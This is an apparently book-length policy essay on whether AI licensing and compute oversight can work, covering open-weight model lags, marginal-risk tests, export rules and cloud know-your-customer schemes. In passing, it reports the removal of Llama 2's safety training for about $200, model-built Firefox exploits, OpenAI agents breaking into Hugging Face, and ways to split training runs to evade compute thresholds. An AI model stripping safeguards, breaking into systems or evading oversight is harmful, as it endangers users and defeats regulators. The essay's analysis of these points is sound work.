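In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against a policy of non-proliferation, under which only licensed organisations could build the most advanced models. Malicious developers would not apply for a licence, they said, so a government would have to monitor data centres to find them. As costs fell, it would have to monitor ever smaller customers and persuade nearly every other country to do the same. A threshold that covered only the most powerful models might be more practical, but in their view it would "at most, buy a few years".

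They gave two examples of falling costs. One was the 44-fold improvement in image recognition, which they described as a fall in price, though the original study counted operations. The other was Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, which they estimated had cost less than $1 million. It trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate is plausible but near the bottom of the range.

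The reply is that a licence needs to cover only the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in models trained by the largest investors, and conclude that overseeing those investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, a government could find out what the new models can do and prepare for their spread. The companies could use their best models for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

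Both sides agree that a licence gains time, but they disagree about whether a few years is worth having. That depends on the licence's purpose. A licence meant to keep other people from getting an ability fails once they can afford to build a model that has it, but one meant to make the leading companies careful with their newest models can keep working as long as those companies lead.

Events have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how fast costs fall. In their image-recognition example, the cost fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year, well below any central estimate for language models since. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests 21 months after GPT-4's release. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and DeepSeek's final training run cost $5.6 million, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year. DeepSeek is in China, so an American licensing requirement would not have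 applied to it, which supports their point about international cooperation.

They have been less accurate so far about the number of developers. They predicted that once costs were low enough, too many people would be able to build such models for anyone to police. That may be true of models as capable as those of 2023, but only a handful of companies still build the most advanced models, and their growing budgets make it harder for others to join them. The models that alarmed governments in 2026 also fit Pilz and colleagues' prediction, since they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a licensing authority could easily have identified.

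Such an authority would get a new period of warning with each generation of models, while older abilities kept spreading beyond its control. By the estimates above, someone with $1 million would have to wait between one and a half and four years for an ability that costs $100 million, and much less if the developer published the weights. Whether that is long enough depends on the ability. Anthropic used the delay with Mythos to let selected organisations repair their software, and those flaws will stay repaired when cheaper models arrive. In biology the attacker may keep the advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

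## Can oversight reach a model whose weights anyone can download?

It can take years for costs to fall enough for a small developer to afford to build a model with a new ability. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that already has the ability, anyone can download them the same day. In 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A licence could stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

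### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, ban abusers, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can also remove the model's existing safeguards.

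Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer could not meet some of the licence conditions in *Certified Safe*, such as monitoring and recall. The regulator could punish the developer, but people who download the model hold no licence and so have no conditions to breach. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would cover modified versions of a model, but officials would still have to find the people running them.

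Developers usually publish weights under an "open-source licence". Unlike a regulatory licence, this is a private agreement that sets out what users may do with the weights. Some of these agreements forbid harmful uses, but the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter anyone planning a crime.

### From LLaMA to Kimi

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and tried to keep control of the weights by offering them only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the files directly between computers. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

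Open models were then well behind the leaders. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first model of this kind but did not fully catch up.

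*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they have a point that much has changed since. They judge that two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026.

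### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI compared open and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long it had been since any model first scored higher than that day's best open model. The average was four months.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That was above the 150.0 GPT-5 scored the previous August but below the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That rule is generous, and the average gap rises to six months if the open model must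 have the higher score outright.

Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best work unreleased, and the index can't include models outsiders haven't tested.

AISI measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One simulation requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older.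 AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
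| AISI, internal cyber tests | Models from January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber, but the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is back at six to seven months, and Epoch's general measure had been three months for the period before October 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend. But every gap in the table is under a year, and the open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

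### What a few months is worth to a regulator

A regulator that restricts only the leading closed models can expect similar abilities to appear without safeguards some months later. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, though AISI warned against this kind of projection because Mythos was an unusually large jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

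Six months is long enough for a software company to fix a flaw, but the fix protects only people who have installed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could identify a flaw from its published fix. Firefox's developers had published security fixes before sending them to users, and the model used these to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use that time to find flaws therefore also need to deliver fixes much faster.

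The lag also limits how long a licensing authority can take. If approval delayed every leading closed model by six months, open models from countries without a licence could catch up with the closed models legally on sale. But the delay might slow the open models as well, because some of their developers seem to train them on the outputs of closed models (distillation), which they can't do until those models are released. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its design.

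### The case for publishing

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening in June because of a letter they had never seen. A business running an open model on its own machines could have continued working. It could also have kept its data private, adapted the model to its needs and been sure that nobody would change it without warning. For a hospital or a government outside the United States, this independence may matter more than having the best model.

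Open weights also let outsiders examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. An authority that licensed models would want independent expertise of this kind, which is hard to develop if only the developers can study how their models work.

There is also an economic argument for open models, which give small firms something to build on and put pressure on the prices of the few companies at the frontier. An essay in Just Security argues that most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to build a frontier model. It argues that if the United States shut down its own open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress might not slow at all.

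Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

### The case for restricting some releases

Regulators can correct most mistakes, such as wrongly blocking a model, which they can approve the following month. But if they wrongly allow a model's weights to be published, nobody can undo it. This matters a great deal if the model could help somebody cause mass casualties, and nobody may know whether it could until months after its release, when people have found better ways to use it.

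Open models are already being misused. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Defenders may not benefit equally from open models. A critic of Delangue quoted by The Next Web said that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

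Openness is easiest to defend for ordinary models and restriction for a small number of unusually dangerous ones, so the two positions conflict less than the public debate suggests. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. The difficult cases are models that are both very useful and somewhat dangerous, which probably include the leading open models of 2026.

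### What does an open model add?

One way to judge an open-weight release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against licensing in 2023, set out a version of this test with colleagues in 2024. The assessor asks what the threat is, how serious it would be without open models, what defences exist, what evidence there is that open models make it worse, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. The assessor must also state any assumptions.

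Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI similarly adapted the model to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with open models that were already available. At least one of them did about as well, so OpenAI concluded that publishing the model would add only a little to the risk.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to what a criminal could do with a search engine, and much less to what they could do with GLM-5.2. A closed model may be more capable than either, but its developer can ban the criminal. As with the staged release of GPT-2, small steps can also add up. If each new open model adds 10 per cent to the risk and the assessor compares it only with the one before, then after ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

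1.1^10 ≈ 2.6,

although no single release looked serious. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in a particular year, would avoid this. But it would also lead an authority to block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download.

The US government used the marginal-risk test in July 2024, after President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, what to do about powerful models with published weights. NTIA (2024) considered restricting weights and simply promoting openness, but chose a middle course. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act on it, but not restrict the models then available. The evidence might come from compulsory audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

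NTIA acknowledged that quantifying marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult" and that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Its advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is weak evidence about those of 2026, which can do things no public model could do then.

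### What governments have done

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to write the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, supply information to businesses that build on their models, or appoint a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Guidelines from the European Commission exclude licences that forbid commercial use or set special terms for companies with many users, so Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify.

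The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, but several strong open models fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission could designate such models individually, and newer ones may cross the threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026.

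That is only a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act. On these estimates, neither would cover any Chinese model released by then, including open models a few months behind the American leaders. The laws also do little about later users. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most modifications use far less.

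US federal policy has mostly favoured open model weights. The export control on model weights that the Biden administration announced in January 2025 exempted published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish more. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026 doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

Chinese open models have been more controversial. In the summer of 2026 some officials suggested restricting them in response to the alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making American companies liable for hosting the models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its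 export blacklist over distillation, wrote Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. (Zhipu was already on it for other reasons.)

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order also covers tools built by other companies on DeepSeek's open code, and federal contractors must keep DeepSeek out of their systems, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The department feared that DeepSeek would send government data to servers in China. This is a good reason to ban its chatbot, but a weaker one to ban a copy of the model that runs on an agency's own computers. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory. Private citizens and most companies can still download the weights.

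China may do more than the United States to restrict its own open models. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. A model would be covered if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Kimi K3 already exceeds the size threshold. ChinaTalk notes that size is a better guide than compute to the strongest Chinese models, because their developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each word. Developers could still stay under the size threshold by building slightly smaller models.

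China's proposed export controls on AI could become the closest thing anywhere to a licence for publishing weights, but the licence might be a formality. The ministry has suggested that open-source releases could get their licences automatically, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that technology that is already public would be exempt. In early December the rule was still a proposal, although exporters already had to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad.

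Chinese developers have become more cautious in the meantime. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. It is hard to say whether the proposed rule caused this, since Alibaba may also expect to earn more from a closed model.

### Where control is still possible

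The best time for oversight is before the weights are published, when an authority can test the model, ask the developer to remove dangerous abilities, or refuse to allow publication. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. A country could require every developer to do this by law, but the law would bind only developers within its reach, and in 2026 most of the leading open models came from China.

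After a model's weights are published, an authority can still put pressure on the companies that distribute the model or run it for others. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) opposes most such controls but also focuses on the firms that provide access. A website that hosts weights can delete them, which would stop casual users but not determined ones, as Meta learned with LLaMA.

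Companies that run open models for paying customers are more useful to a regulator, because the largest models are too big for most people to run themselves. Even at half a byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights needs a terabyte of memory, about 30 times as much as a good laptop has. Many users therefore rent access from a company, which can watch for abuse and ban customers much as OpenAI can. A criminal group with enough money could still buy its own machines, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

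Once an ability has spread, the remaining option is to make attacks less likely to succeed. Software companies can release security fixes sooner, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests. These measures work whether an attacker uses a licensed model, a stolen one or a free download. But they are slow and expensive, and many hospitals and small businesses would struggle to carry them out in the four to seven months that AISI measured.

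## Can governments oversee AI through chips and rented computing power?

Many proposals for overseeing AI start with hardware, because the thousands of chips used to train a model can't be copied as easily as its weights. The United States already restricts who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent them abroad. These rules are meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, and they set no safety conditions for models. But similar methods could help a government find the developers that a licensing law would cover.

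### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. One reason is that large clusters of chips are hard to hide. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, a developer would need

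10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so these chips would use about 41 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A site that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images. But the images don't show what the chips are computing, and a determined government could build underground.

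Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is much harder to keep people from using an idea, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and their specifications show how fast they are.

Finally, very few companies can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, could build. Controls on AI data-centre chips could leave nearly all other computing unaffected, because they made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

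A government could use its control over chips to find out who is training large models, steer computing power towards some projects, or enforce a law. Some enforcement ideas are speculative. For example, a chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence, or a very large training run might need approval from several parties before it could start. Sastry and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a remote off switch, and they disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable.

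These measures could make a licence requirement for building models easier to enforce, though they don't impose one themselves. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, companies would report how much compute they planned to use, and a regulator could check those reports against the records of whoever supplied the chips.

### The cloud helps developers start and makes them easier to see

Renting chips lets a company with no hardware attempt a training run that it otherwise couldn't, because it doesn't have to build a data centre, which can cost several billion dollars. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that would cost about $140 million.

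Cloud providers bill by the hour, so they know which chips each customer uses and for how long. Outside China, a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres that can train large models. A provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recover a chip after allowing its export. This is largely why Egan and Heim preferred controls on cloud access to controls on chip sales in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

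But cloud providers can't report on developers that own their chips, as Google does. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to keep similar records on themselves. Providers also have a financial reason to accept big customers, and some have invested in them. Amazon, for instance, owns part of Anthropic, though Amazon's researchers still reported the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June order.

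### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out computing power, an idea Microsoft had already put forward.

The government would first set a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate at about 2 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), and reviewing the figure regularly. The provider would then convert each customer's chip-hours into operations. A customer running 4,000 rented H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach that threshold after about 145 days. Egan and Heim recommended warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which the provider would get on about days 72 and 116.

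The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before the customer crossed the threshold. It would collect proof of incorporation and the names of the company's directors and ultimate owners, then check them against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for. If the provider hadn't finished these checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut the customer off.

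The provider would next check the customer against a government list of warning signs. These might include being on a US sanctions list, having money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need. The provider would report customers that matched, keep records and watch for changes in use. The government could order it to suspend a customer that broke the rules, and fine a provider that ignored its duties.

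For all of these steps, the provider would rely on details it already knows from the order, such as chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips were connected, without reading the customer's code or data. This protects privacy but gives only a rough idea of what the customer is doing, because training a model and running a finished one both take a lot of computing power. Some providers also sell services designed so that even they can't see the customer's code or data.

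Banking history suggests that enforcement would matter a great deal. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers also learned to split large sums into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

A customer that passed the checks could train its model without asking the government for permission, so the scheme isn't a licence. But if a legislature required a licence or an audit, providers could refuse to rent a large cluster to anyone without one.

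### US rules before November 2026

The United States came fairly close to adopting such a scheme for foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identities of foreign account holders to combat hacking. In an October 2023 order, President Biden called for similar checks on foreigners who rented enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations.

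In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would have been exempt. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which removed much of the basis for the reporting duty, but left his own 2021 order in place.

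Biden's last major attempt to control computing power was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with the easiest terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips many others could import. It also contained the short-lived control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

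By then Chinese companies, which couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, were renting them. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers to be careful with data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, but the warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence rather than commercial AI.

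In January 2026 the administration made it easier to sell chips directly to China. BIS had normally refused such exports, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter can send China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must have know-your-customer checks in place to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the application must list remote users linked to China, Russia and several other countries.

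This change did not apply to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. BIS might therefore approve an export of H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai, but would normally refuse one to the same company's data centre in Singapore.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

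A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, computing power of more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

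The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Norway starts renting more than that amount to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Computing power used only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites and social networks do, is exempt.

BIS expects the chip supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its own clients, including whether any of them have Chinese or other listed owners. If the centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt (National Law Review, 2026). This resembles Egan and Heim's scheme, except that the chip supplier shares the work of checking and the main question is who owns the customer.

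BIS is particularly worried that chips shipped to one country will end up in another, so it requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all of this. As in its dispute with Anthropic, the problem is BIS's own earlier advice that remote use is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, has still not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS may have clearer authority to regulate the sale of chips than what a foreign data centre later does with them.

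### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

That is 95 eight-chip servers, or only five racks of a newer Nvidia system. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

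With the figures rounded, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second deliver

750 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long some other training runs would take at this rate.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP | Time with 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 2 model (2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1 month |
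| DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and similar open models | 4–6 × 10^24 | 5–8 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 1 year |
| Largest Chinese runs by October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

The limit is low enough to rule out a frontier model, since training one would take ten years and no developer would wait that long. But a Chinese company that stayed just below the limit could still train something like the best open models of early 2026 in well under a year. As algorithms improve, it will be able to do more with the same chips. The rule is therefore more likely to slow Chinese developers than to stop them.

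### A rule about customers, not models

The San Francisco company imagined earlier, which plans to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, could rent 32,000 H100s from the Norwegian data centre. That is more than 40 times the limit, but nobody would need a licence under the new data-centre rule, because the company isn't Chinese. This would be true even if the company had no safety plan or intended to publish the weights.

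The rule also covers customers that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the San Francisco company did either with rented chips above the limit, the data centre could need a licence because of the company's Chinese client, not the model's abilities.

The rule also concerns only exports, so on its face it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in the United States. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify such a customer.

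A safety regulator would instead need rules that apply to any customer above a much higher threshold, whatever its nationality, and that cover data centres at home as well as abroad. Suppliers and data centres are now setting up much of the necessary record-keeping for other reasons.

### Splitting a run between providers or sites

Customers can evade a threshold by renting from several providers. Someone who wants 10^26 FLOP could buy 10^25 from each of ten companies. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing that information. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

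The November rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which share work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unlinked centres and do different work at each. If it connected them for one training run, they would probably count as linked, though their operators might not realise it.

Connecting distant sites is also technically difficult. During training, chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and an ordinary internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods reduce this traffic, for example by letting each site train alone for a while before the sites combine their results.

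In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, a developer spreads a run over several large clusters. Epoch AI describes in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build bigger single sites first. A regulator could still find such a developer, because every site would be enormous.

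In decentralised training, many small data centres or individuals pool their chips over the internet. This is a more serious threat to oversight because there may be no large site to find and no single company that can stop the training run. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered decentralised training infeasible on a massive scale. Start-ups have since trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, and the model in one project, Nous Research's Consilience, has 40 billion.

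Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. If the largest centralised runs use around 10^26 FLOP, the largest decentralised ones use roughly 10^23 FLOP, which 750 H100s could deliver in four days.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that if these methods keep improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade. It also discusses the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller's argument that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all computing. This would be a strong objection to a rule covering every model, but it is weaker against one covering only the largest training runs, as long as those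 runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in a few places.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Export controls create an incentive to smuggle, and Sastry and colleagues note that Chinese buyers were already trying to do so by early 2024. The low limit in the November rule makes hidden clusters hard to find, because 750 H100s draw only about one megawatt. That is far below the 10 megawatts above which BIS had told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres. A government can see a frontier cluster in satellite images, but to find a cluster of 750 chips it depends on honest paperwork, informants and inspections.

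China also makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This shows how far behind China is in hardware, but the Huawei data centre still has many times the capacity that the rule allows a Chinese company to rent.

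American controls give China a stronger reason to close that gap. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on cloud access partly because it would push Chinese companies to use their own chips or other countries' data centres, and the United States would then know less about what they were doing. The November rule lets BIS grant licences, so it stops short of a ban, but it will have much the same effect if BIS refuses nearly all applications.

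### Privacy, and dangers that need few chips

Computing records can reveal a good deal about a company's research. A list of who is training what, and at what scale, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and a government could misuse it. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out small-scale computing and collecting as little information as possible.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect few customers. The November rule is more intrusive in one respect, because a foreign data centre must check who owns its clients, including those that will never train a large model, to know whether any are Chinese.

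Controls on large clusters also can't prevent harm that needs little computing power. Researchers spent about $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2's chat model, which then answered most harmful requests. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, so a criminal with stolen or downloaded weights would stay well below any threshold discussed here. Specialised biological models can also be dangerous at a small scale.

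Falling costs will make more of these abilities possible on chips that nobody monitors, so Sastry and colleagues want society to use the large clusters to develop defences in the meantime.

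## Would licensing do more harm than the gap it fills?

Even if a government could locate every large training run, it would still have to decide whether to require licences for them. Some of the people who most want AI regulated think licensing is the wrong way to do it.

### Protection for the companies that already lead

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone. That week Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets and opposes most new regulation, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* that he could easily afford to support one. OpenAI had billions of dollars in backing and could pay for compliance. A start-up might not be able to, and would have a reason to stay below whatever size triggered the rules.

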